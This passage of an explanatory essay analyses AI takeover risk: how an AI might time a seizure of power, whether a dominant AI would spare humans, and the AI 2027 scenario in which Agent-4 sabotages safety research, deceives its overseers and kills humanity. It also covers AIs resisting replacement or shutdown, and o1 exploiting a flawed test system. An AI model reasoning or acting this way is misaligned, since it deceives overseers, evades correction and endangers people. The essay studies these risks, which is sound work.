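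Participants in the two experiments discussed policies or gave away part of a small bonus. Nobody asked them to betray an employer or break the law. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI seeking accomplices could use either, and it could also pay or threaten people.

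An AI might not need accomplices if people in important jobs already followed its advice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in data analysis to work with an AI agent and recommend whether to keep a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

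The specialists had no strong reason to resist, because both options were reasonable. They might have refused advice that was clearly harmful. But an AI that advised thousands of officials could influence many decisions without suggesting anything that looked wrong, for example by favouring whichever reasonable option gave AI systems more access.

### Killing everyone

RAND's May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* asks whether AI could kill every human being, not whether it would want to. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, says he and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

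The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The researchers thought engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone, though an AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. They could not rule out extinction from such diseases.

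Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But the RAND researchers concluded that deliberately releasing enormous quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, they called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

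Vermeer says an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

The last of these is especially hard to overcome, because today's AI would lose its electricity and repairs before it could reach the survivors. *Extinction of the human species* also stresses that such a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across all the environments in which humans live, and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children.

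The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, criticises the RAND report in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that a superintelligence would not have to limit itself to three methods that people already understand. This is true but hard to test, because nobody can calculate the effects of a weapon nobody has thought of.

Its better objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. One reader replied that RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction and was not trying to reassure anyone about lesser disasters.

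The Dutch example shows that a conqueror may need to kill very few people, but not that conquest is easy. Germany already had an army in the country and was threatening to bomb other cities. Its control lasted five years, until other countries' armies ended it. An AI would need comparable force, and it would have to hold off every country that had not surrendered. If it defeated them all, though, no other country could end its control.

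An AI that wanted control rather than extinction would not need everything on Vermeer's list. It could rely on human workers to run the power stations, as human rulers do, though its rule would be less secure while they could still strike. An AI would need complete independence from people to survive after killing everyone, but probably not to take control.

### Whether a takeover faces the same delays as medicine

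A takeover would face some of the same delays as a cure for ageing, but not all of them.

| Cause of delay | Life extension | Taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what works | Months or years for each test | Often seconds for hacking, but much longer for new weapons or robots |
| Getting permission | Regulators have to approve treatments | None |
| Building machines | Factories that can supply billions of people | Few if people keep working, many if the AI has to replace them |
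| Reaching people | Billions of patients | The people and systems that could stop the AI |
| Opposition | Fairly little | Armies, security staff and perhaps other AI systems |
| Failure | Researchers can try another treatment | May be final |

The first four rows mostly favour a takeover. For example, an AI trying to break into a computer learns at once whether it has succeeded.

Opposition and the cost of failure make a takeover harder than medicine. Suppose that an attempt has ten steps and ends in discovery if any of them fails. With a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, the whole attempt succeeds with probability

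0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Even if each step had a 99 per cent chance of working, a plan to disempower humanity that needed ten steps to succeed would fail almost one time in ten. By contrast, a company testing five unrelated treatments, each with only a 10 per cent chance of working, has a 41 per cent chance that at least one does. It can also learn from the ones that fail. An AI could practise hacking on copies of real software, but it could not rehearse a war against the whole world.

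An AI that expected people to shut it down after a failed attempt to take power would have a good reason to wait until it was almost certain to succeed. That would give people more time. But waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers keep replacing their models, and a newer model might have different aims. An AI that expected to be replaced next month might act now despite poor odds, because it would not get another chance.

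Even if each AI gets only one attempt, humanity may face many attempts. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a reader points out that every later AI must also be safe unless existing ones can stop it. If 20 different systems each had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

This assumes that people learn nothing from failed attempts. A serious one might lead governments to impose much stricter controls, though a minor one might change little.

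The slowest part of a takeover would probably be building so many robots and factories that the AI no longer needs people. But an AI could do this openly and leave most of the work to people. Companies are already building robots and datacentres because they expect to make money from them, and Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to wait while people build more.

The dates from earlier examples allow a rough comparison with medicine. If powerful AI arrived in 2028, regulators might approve a treatment for ageing between 2033 and 2038, and most people might have it between 2038 and 2043. If robot production doubled every year after 2030, the world would have ten million humanoid robots in 2033. If that were enough, AI could do without people by about the time of the earliest approval, and at least five years before most people received the treatment.

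The threshold of ten million robots is invented, and the robots might not be skilled enough when they reach that number. If they took ten years longer, most people would receive the treatment first, provided that AI could not take control while it still needed human workers. If it could, a lack of capable robots would not delay it, and the main obstacles would be security, rival AI systems and the risk of failure. The delay from these obstacles is not predictable, unlike the delay from a five-year clinical trial.

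### People who use AI to seize power

An AI helping a small group of people seize power might not need to be as capable as an AI seizing power alone. A president or the head of an AI company would already have computers, money, legal authority and a good reason to be giving orders. Nobody would have to hide the AI or find it a base to operate from. The AI would not need aims of its own, because it would pursue the group's, and the group's supporters could keep it running.

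Coup plotters often lack enough people willing to carry out the coup. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI that replaced soldiers, police and officials might not refuse. It would have to do their jobs well and follow orders, but would not need to outwit humanity.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive AI would also have the advantage of deciding which positions their models argue for, even if every political campaign could use the same models. That control would probably matter more in close contests than in a seizure of power, given how little covert persuasion achieved in the eight-week experiment.

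A group that took over one country would not have disempowered humanity, since other governments would have their own armies, nuclear weapons and AI. The group would have to defeat or outgrow them. If it did, all but a few people would lose their influence over the future. Counting this as disempowerment means that people would need to have received the benefits by an earlier date.

Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup. This requires an AI that sometimes disobeys the people in charge of it, while protection against a misaligned AI depends partly on those people being able to correct it or switch it off. An AI could refuse to attack a parliament and still let its developers shut it down. But if the developers were planning the coup, they could retrain the AI until it stopped refusing, unless somebody outside the company had the power to prevent them.

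## The argument that sparing humans costs a dominant AI almost nothing

Some researchers who take the danger of an AI takeover seriously think people might well survive one. An AI that had taken control and grown too strong for people to threaten could kill everyone, but they think keeping people alive would take almost none of its resources. Even a very weak wish to do so might be enough.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues in a reply to Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that sparing humans would take almost none of a dominant AI's resources. He guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He says people would willingly spend far more than that on all sorts of causes, including respect for gods they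 are fairly sure don't exist.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that under a billionth of a dominant AI's resources would probably be enough to preserve the whole Earth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Keeping them alive in shelters while wrecking the rest of the planet would take a share somewhere between the two.

### Why sparing people costs time

Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would kill them while pursuing other projects. It could burn plants and animals for energy. It might also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, written to accompany their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI could boil the oceans to cool its computers. Leaving a gap in the collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth would take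 some effort, because the gap would have to follow the planet around its orbit.

To avoid killing people, the AI would have to build shelters for them or move its heavy industry into space sooner than it otherwise would. Greenblatt thinks the resulting delay would be the AI's largest loss. He expects it to last less than a month, and very probably less than a year.

A delay matters because the universe is expanding. Every year, a few distant galaxies pass the point beyond which nothing leaving the Earth could ever catch them. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and that this region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. A month's delay would therefore cost

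1 / (5 billion × 12) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

of the reachable universe, or one part in 60 billion. The proportion is similar for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light. Ord assumes that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

By this measure, an AI would lose Greenblatt's trillionth by waiting about two days, and his billionth by waiting about five years. It could spend much longer than a month protecting the Earth and still stay below his limit.

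By Ord's figures, the Sun produces about 10⁻²⁰ of all the starlight within reach. An AI that left humanity the entire Sun would give up less than a billionth of what it would lose by waiting a month.

Soares also argues that an AI might kill people because they might build a second superintelligence. A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that running them would take little energy compared with keeping the person alive. But the guards would have to be extremely reliable, because to a patient AI, even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would be 60 times as bad as a month's delay.

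### How weak the motive can be

A month's delay means losing a tiny share of the universe, but that share is about a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars. Whether a weak motive to spare humans is enough depends on whether the AI measures the loss as a share of the total or as an absolute amount.

One person might give a thousandth of her wealth to keep a museum open, however rich she was, while another would never give more than £20. If both became billionaires and the museum needed a million pounds, only the first would save it. Similarly, an AI willing to spend a 60-billionth of everything on humanity would wait a month, but an AI willing to give up at most a thousand stars would not.

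Greenblatt imagines an AI that would use a share of its resources on humans, while Yudkowsky and Soares think more in terms of absolute amounts. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need about 800 gigawatts. They argue that a superintelligence would provide this only if it preferred the result to everything else it could do with that power. People are generous in both ways, and nobody knows which kind of generosity, if either, training would produce in an AI.

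### If the AI is impatient

The calculation so far assumes that the AI values a galaxy in ten billion years as much as one today. Suppose instead that it discounts the future at 3 per cent a year. If sparing people delayed its whole expansion by a month, every later gain would arrive a month late, and the AI would lose

1 − 1.03^(−1/12) ≈ 0.25%

of the value of its future. That is about 150 million times what the same month would cost a patient AI.

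| Delay | Loss with no discounting | Loss at 3 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 10⁻¹² | 0.016% |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.25% |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9% |
| Five years | 10⁻⁹ | 14% |

An AI would need a far stronger motive to give up a quarter of one per cent of its resources, which is what a month's delay amounts to at this discount rate. Greenblatt gives only about a 30 per cent chance that an AI would care enough about keeping humans alive to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on it. Some of those AIs would still refuse to wait a month, since that would take two and a half times that share.

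A month's delay would reduce the value an AI places on its future by less than a billionth only if its discount rate were below about 0.0000012 per cent a year. Such an AI would value something a million years away at about 99 per cent of its value today. No human is that patient, but an AI doesn't age and might have no reason to prefer getting things sooner. However, training might teach it to treat any delay as a loss.

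An impatient AI would care almost nothing about distant galaxies, because it could not reach them for millions of years. It would care much more about the Sun and the nearest stars. It could still spare the Earth's sunlight and lose little, since that is only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. But the AI would start on Earth, so the Earth's oceans and metals would be the quickest for it to use.

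Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from the distant future and more reason to accept a deal from humans now. An AI that has taken over is therefore more likely to be patient than one picked at random. But this would mainly rule out extremely impatient AIs. An AI that discounts the future at 3 per cent a year would lose only 14 per cent of the prize's value if a takeover took five years.

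### If several AIs compete

AIs might still threaten one another even when people cannot threaten any of them. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days can greatly affect which AI gets the available resources, even though it has almost no effect on the total that the AIs can reach.

Suppose two rivals have industries of the same size, growing at the same rate, and one stops growing for a month to protect people. If industry doubles every year, the one that stopped will end the month with 94 per cent as much as its rival. If industry doubles every month, it will have half as much, and if it doubles every week, only about 5 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar think robots could eventually multiply about that fast. An AI that cared quite a lot about people might still refuse to fall so far behind.

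The AIs could all agree to wait. Each would then lose only its share of the 60-billionth, but it would have to trust the others or be able to check on them. Soares doubts there would be a long struggle over resources, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. That AI would then give up less by sparing people, but this would help them only if it wanted to spare them.

### The billionaire's $77

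Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault will not send somebody $77 merely because he would hardly notice the loss. If he did send it, it would be because he wanted to, and his wealth would have little to do with it. If he gave $77 to every possible cause, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them.

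This is a good answer to people who say that superintelligence will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky says that this is the only claim he means to refute. Greenblatt doesn't make that claim. He agrees that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them all, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how likely an AI is to have such a reason.

People could not count on earning their $77 either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky replies that this assumes both countries go on existing. When cars replaced horses, many horses became worth less than the hay they ate, and their owners sent them to glue factories. A superintelligence could likewise take the land and sunlight people need and use them to produce something it valued more than people's work.

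An AI might also want so little that it never needed the Earth. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at such an AI, because they make more money from one that persists with hard problems. His example is a security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the test system and used it to start the software and get the answer. This shows persistence at a task that people had set, which is much less than wanting every star. But if even one powerful AI wanted to expand, the AIs that wanted little would have to stop it or reach an agreement with it.

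Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. Allowing for impatience, competition and mistakes, he puts the chance that it has such a motive and acts on it sufficiently to spare them at about 70 per cent. A reader who accepted his general reasoning put the chance of the AI caring even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Neither has data on superintelligent AI, so their reasoning matters more than their estimates.

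### Traces of human values

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov writes that learning from human writing, or partly successful safety training, might leave a superintelligence with roughly the attitude people would have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if we could save them safely while giving up almost nothing. Christiano similarly expects AI systems to have messy preferences, as people do. He could believe that the chance of an AI caring a little about the civilisation that made it is as low as 50 per cent, but not 10 per cent.

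One of Nesov's readers objected that people have often failed to protect indigenous peoples and other species, so an AI that learned from people might be no better. Nesov's essay partly answers this by noting that we mostly endanger species that are costly to protect. Another reader added that humanity would survive if AI systems spent the same fraction of their resources on people as people spend on endangered species. That is probably right, but people choose which animals to save, and they put much more effort into saving pandas than beetles.

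In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger objection. They say that an AI might well pick up some preference about people, but its other preferences would distort that preference. Even people who love nature might get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that liked humans might likewise change them into something it liked better.

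An AI might also interpret a kind wish badly. If it wanted free people to get what they want, it might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all living things count as people about equally, and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the reality to be stranger. Soares concludes that making a superintelligence care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

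These examples are more convincing about how well people would live than about whether they would survive. People forced to follow the values of the 2020s forever would still be alive. But some outcomes barely count as survival. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes people so much without their consent that they become somebody else. Nobody knows whether an AI with a faint preference from training would usually protect the people who exist or replace them with an improved version.

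### Payment from other civilisations

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. Greenblatt suggests that it might eventually meet aliens who cared about humanity. Only a tiny fraction of civilisations would have to care, because sparing humans would take so little of the AI's resources. Soares accepts that an AI might keep scans of people's brains to sell to aliens, but doesn't think this is a good reason to tell people that they will live. Being scanned would be a poor substitute for survival if the scans sat in storage for a billion years first.

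People could also reward an AI for sparing humans. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles many galaxies, it should run very realistic simulations of worlds on the verge of building AGI. In some of them, an AI will take over. If it promises never to harm the people there and leaves them free, the humans running the simulation will reward it with ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

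An AI that had just taken over our own world could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Let p be the chance that it is. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one planet, the Earth, if it isn't. So it should spare them if

10p > 1 − p

p > 1/11 ≈ 9%

Ten planets is much too small a reward in this example. If sparing people delays the AI by even an hour, it loses millions of stars on Ord's figures. For a month's delay at the same odds, the reward would have to be about two and a half galaxies. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could give that up, but fewer people might agree to it.

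This is a form of what philosophers call acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Soares, whom Matolcsi quotes, has several objections. One is that humanity may already be almost certain to fail. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, its probability is

2⁻⁷⁵ ≈ 1 / (4 × 10²²)

Soares argues that so few worlds would succeed that, even if they gave up everything, they could secure barely one star for those that failed, out of the 10²¹ to 10²³ within reach. Matolcsi thinks humanity's chances are much better than that. Soares also suspects that the successful worlds would rather keep their galaxies for themselves. Matolcsi personally promises to compensate an AI that spares humanity, and wrote the essay mainly so that a future AI would read it and take the offer seriously.

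This argument is hard to judge. The AI has to commit while it is still too limited to check whether it is in a simulation, and it has to guess correctly what the people running the simulation want. It might also receive better offers for doing something else with the Earth. Still, the argument doesn't require the AI to like people, so it could work even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training.

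### Living well without control

Nesov thinks people might do very well on whatever share of resources an AI allowed them. He assumes the AI has reached technological maturity, the stage at which nearly every physically possible technology exists. Good design would then take it almost no effort, and only matter and energy would be scarce. It would also have no use for human labour, so it would have no reason to treat people as farmers treat chickens or as conquerors have treated their subjects.

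But the disempowerment would be permanent. If the AI left humanity only the solar system, eight billion people and all their descendants would have to share one star, whereas dividing the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally would give everyone alive today two and a half galaxies.

Nesov thinks this matters even to people who have everything they want today. A mind needs matter to grow, so no human mind could ever match the AIs in charge. When the stars burn out, those with the smallest reserves will have to stop or shrink first. An enormous number of people who could have lived in other galaxies would also never exist. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this future to life in a terrarium and call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

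Many people would accept the terrarium if the alternative were death, and might not miss galaxies they had never expected to own. But they would have no protection if the AI's attitude changed. One of Nesov's readers called the balance very fragile, because people would die if the AI valued them slightly less and would share power with it if it valued them slightly more. Nesov replied, in effect, that competent AIs would take care to keep their values from drifting, so a small concern for people could last indefinitely.

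Sparing humanity would take up only a tiny share of the reachable universe, and delaying superintelligence would also lose only a tiny share. If humanity took 1,000 years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, it would lose about one part in 5 million of the reachable universe. Nesov thinks this would be far better than accepting a sliver of it within ten years. Bostrom (2003) similarly calculated that, for someone who counts all future lives equally, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. But everyone alive today would die during a 1,000-year wait unless medicine or brain preservation saved them.

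### Whether the survivors would get the benefits

An AI this powerful could easily provide long lives and material plenty. Ord estimates that humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts of power. A hundred times that would still be less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If ageing is curable, a technologically mature AI would already know how to cure it and would not have to wait for anyone's approval. Survivors might therefore get these benefits sooner under AI rule than under human rule.

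An AI with a strong enough motive to prevent human extinction might still have no motive to cure anybody. The benefits people received would depend on what the AI wanted to preserve.

| What the AI keeps | What people alive today would get |
|---|---|
| Genetic data and records, to recreate humanity later | Nothing, because they would die |
| Brain scans in storage | Nothing, unless somebody ran the scans |
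| Running uploads | Uploading and perhaps very long lives, whether or not they had agreed |
| People in shelters | Survival, and anything else the AI chose to add |
| The Earth, otherwise left alone | Whatever they could develop themselves |
| A small share of resources, managed for people's good | All three benefits |

Nesov expects something like the last row, but he thinks an AI that is sufficiently reluctant to give up resources might choose the first row, since humanity would still have a future of some kind. The ways of preserving humanity that take the fewest resources do the least for people alive now.

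Matolcsi's bargain would come closest to leaving the Earth alone. The AI would earn its ten planets by letting people live freely for at least a billion years and interfering only to stop them from destroying themselves. It could earn up to ten more by improving life on Earth in ways that people approved of, and a cure for ageing would presumably count. If it didn't want the bonus, people would have to find the cure themselves, without powerful AI of their own, because the bargain requires the AI to stop them from building another dangerous one.

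## Whether sparing humans is cheap while control is still contested

An AI that no one could challenge might leave humans alive and lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. That figure does not apply in the transition period, when AI can contest control of the world but humans can still threaten it. During that period, people could cut off its electricity, retrain it or build a rival. If the AI leaves them unharmed, it risks losing control and nearly everything it wanted to use that control for.

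As a share of what the AI would gain by keeping control, sparing humans costs it roughly

c + (p₁ − p₂)

where c is the share of resources it gives up, p₁ is its chance of keeping control if it harms people, and p₂ is its chance if it leaves them unharmed. Suppose p₂ is one percentage point lower than p₁. The AI then gives up a hundredth of the total in security, which is ten million times as much as a billionth of its resources. An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything for humanity would accept an extra risk of only a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

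Even an AI with a much stronger motive, willing to spend a thousandth of its resources on keeping people alive, would accept only a tenth of a percentage point of extra risk to do so.

The one percentage point is invented, and harming people could instead make the AI less secure. In that case p₁ would be lower than p₂, and the AI would gain by sparing them. Whether harming people makes the AI more or less secure depends on how much it still needs them and how well they can resist it.

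### How the danger changes as AI grows stronger

While an AI still depends on human workers, killing many people would endanger it too. It might still harm some people, such as an engineer who had discovered its plans, or use threats to keep others working. It would usually do better to cooperate and wait for robots that could do the workers' jobs, unless it expected its developers to replace it first. People at this stage might have cheap tutoring and legal advice, new drugs for some diseases, and perhaps early trials of treatments for ageing.

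Once robots can do the work that keeps the AI's machines running, mass killing would no longer shut those machines down. But people could still bomb its datacentres or turn another AI against it, and killing them would remove those dangers. This is when the AI is likely to have the most to lose by sparing people. By then, people might have several new medical treatments, but probably not material plenty.

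Even then the AI might wait. Suppose an attack has a 90 per cent chance of success today and would have a 99 per cent chance in a year. Waiting is better for the AI if the chance of people stopping it during that year is below about 9 per cent. It would tend to wait while people trusted it and attack early if they were about to shut it down. People could therefore provoke an attack by preparing to shut the AI down, but they would be defenceless if they didn't prepare.

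*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game. Humans either trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting people who trusted it as by cooperating with them, the game has no stable peaceful outcome. People who understood the AI's incentives would shut it down, and an AI that expected this would fight. The model assumes people know what the AI stands to gain. In reality, they might misjudge the AI's aims and keep trusting it, which would keep the peace for a while but leave them worse off in the end.

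Once nobody can threaten the AI, killing people adds almost nothing to its security, so sparing them does little more than delay it briefly. It could also provide all three radical benefits if it wanted to. Vladimir Nesov therefore argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that the remaining extinction risk lies mainly in the transition period.

Nesov thinks this period could last for decades. The first AIs able to develop technology without human help might worry, as people do, that a superintelligence would not share their aims. Influential groups of them might then enforce a pause on building one until somebody knew how to do it safely. A reader doubted this because it depends on AIs being as attached to their present values as many humans are. Such a pause would give people more time to develop cures, but they would live alongside AIs that still had a security reason to harm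 them.

### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tries to quantify this. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and considers three ways people might die.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people on average, including the cases of extinction |
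| An AI that wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

Greenblatt starts his estimate for industrial expansion from his 70 per cent chance that a weak motive is enough to spare people. He then allows for AIs with stronger motives and for some that do not want rapid expansion. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including the 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

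A weak motive to spare humans does much less to prevent deaths during the takeover, especially if the AI can only just win. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and if there were many rogue AIs, at least one would be more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic. But an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a time. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most of humanity or almost nobody.

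The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The average share of humanity killed is therefore

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51%

or about half. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort", but they do show how much depends on the struggle for control, since an AI that cared slightly about people might still kill billions of them to win.

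### A reply that expects far more deaths

A critic on LessWrong thinks a takeover is more likely to kill almost everyone or hardly anyone than a share in between. The critic gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. If AI takes over, the critic expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50 per cent.

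The most important disagreement is about resistance. In Greenblatt's account, industrial expansion could kill people as a by-product after the AI has won. The critic argues that people would fight desperately to stop machines from boiling the oceans, and that the AI would then have to exterminate them to remove the threat. On this view, the deaths Greenblatt attributes to expansion would happen while control is still contested, when a weak wish to spare people would do much less to protect them.

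The critic also expects defences to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep most patients alive in an epidemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. After that, deaths can rise very fast. The critic compares this to plane crashes, saying that roughly half of fatal crashes kill everyone on board and few kill about half the passengers.

The comparison with plane crashes is weak because everyone on a plane hits the ground together, whereas a country can surrender before most of its people die, as the Netherlands did in 1940. An AI that wanted obedience could also accept a surrender if it believed people would keep to it. The argument about resistance is stronger if the AI needs the land people live on, because surrendering would not save them.

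The critic also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate carefully. When today's models defy people, it is often because they have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and a superintelligence in that state might kill people even at great risk to itself. Greenblatt also allows for mistakes, but mainly by an AI that wants to keep people alive and neglects to do so.

Part of the gap may come from what each of them counts as a takeover. The critic's 89 per cent fits a calculation that leaves out the 63 per cent of futures with few deaths. If everyone dies in the 29 per cent and half of humanity dies on average in the 8 per cent, the result is

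(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

But an AI could seize control and kill hardly anyone, and Greenblatt would count that as a takeover. If takeovers of this kind made up 29 of the 63 percentage points, the critic's figure would fall to 33 out of 66, or 50 per cent. The two could then agree about the average and still disagree about whether it combines two extremes.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), people receive many of the benefits before an AI kills them. Researchers at a leading American company find signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

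By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug". It chooses to make itself useful instead. In 2028, new medicines arrive every week, and the government pays generously to support people who have lost their jobs. Human workers build factories while Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year these factories produce a million robots a month. (In the first half of 2026, real manufacturers shipped about 4,000 humanoid robots a month.)

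In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a shared successor, which they present as a peace deal between the two countries. People now have cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows the AI could overpower them, but it waits unusually long to be sure of winning. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store copies for possible study or revival.

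| Radical benefit | What people receive in the race ending |
|---|---|
| Life extension | Cures for most diseases, but too little time to live much longer |
| Mind uploading | Brain scans in storage after death, without consent |
| Material abundance | Plenty for everyone for about a year |

*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The weekly medicines arrive in 2028 and the end of poverty in 2029. Most of these benefits therefore arrive before the killing but after the AI could take control, while everything seems to be going well.

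The AI also kills people when they can no longer threaten it, because they are in the way of its factories and Agent-4 cared about humans roughly as much as most humans care about insects. There is no massacre during the transition period because the AI is patient and people go on trusting it. The scenario therefore illustrates how dangerous a misaligned AI can be if it has no motive to spare people, even when sparing them would take very little.

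### Whether early benefits are evidence of safety

By 2029 in this story, most people think that researchers have solved alignment. Whether they should think so depends on how often a misaligned AI would have behaved in the same way. Let m be the chance that an AI is misaligned before people see any benefits, and b the chance that a misaligned AI would provide them. If a safe AI always would, the chance that an AI which has provided them is misaligned is

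mb / (mb + 1 − m)

Suppose m, the prior chance that the AI is misaligned, is 50 per cent. If only a fifth of misaligned AIs would provide the benefits, receiving them lowers that chance to about 17 per cent. If nine-tenths would, receiving them lowers it only to about 47 per cent.

In *AI 2027*, b is close to 100 per cent because the benefits help the AI gain power. Useful work earns it more autonomy, and by 2030 it easily gets permission to build factories in places where people live. Receiving benefits rules out some dangerous AIs, such as one that attacks at the first opportunity or cannot pretend to be helpful, but it is only weak evidence against a dangerous AI that is patient and good at planning.

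Good behaviour would be better evidence of an AI's intentions if the AI could already take over with almost no risk, since it would have less reason to pretend. The AI in the scenario behaves well for months even in that position, but decades of good behaviour would be harder to explain as a hostile AI waiting to act. However, people would have to give up their ability to stop the AI before they could get this evidence.

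The researchers in the story have more useful evidence before the benefits arrive. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they disrupt its thinking with random noise, as if it had been putting effort into sabotage. Tools that look inside it also detect thoughts of deception and takeover. But these tools sometimes give false alarms, and the committee has a strong reason to hope this is one.

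The race ending is a counterexample to the idea that an AI which cures diseases and ends poverty must be safe. But it is a story, so it cannot show how likely these events are, and Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending in which people slow down and keep control.

### Bargains between humans and AI

People might do better if the AI gained more from peace than from fighting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein argue from human safety, so their case does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

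They are mainly concerned with AI that has some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an all-out conflict. Under current law, such an AI is a company's property. If its aims match only 40 per cent of the company's, the company will want to replace it with one that matches 80 per cent. The AI will want to resist, and threatening to punish it will not help, because it already expects the company to shut it down or retrain it.

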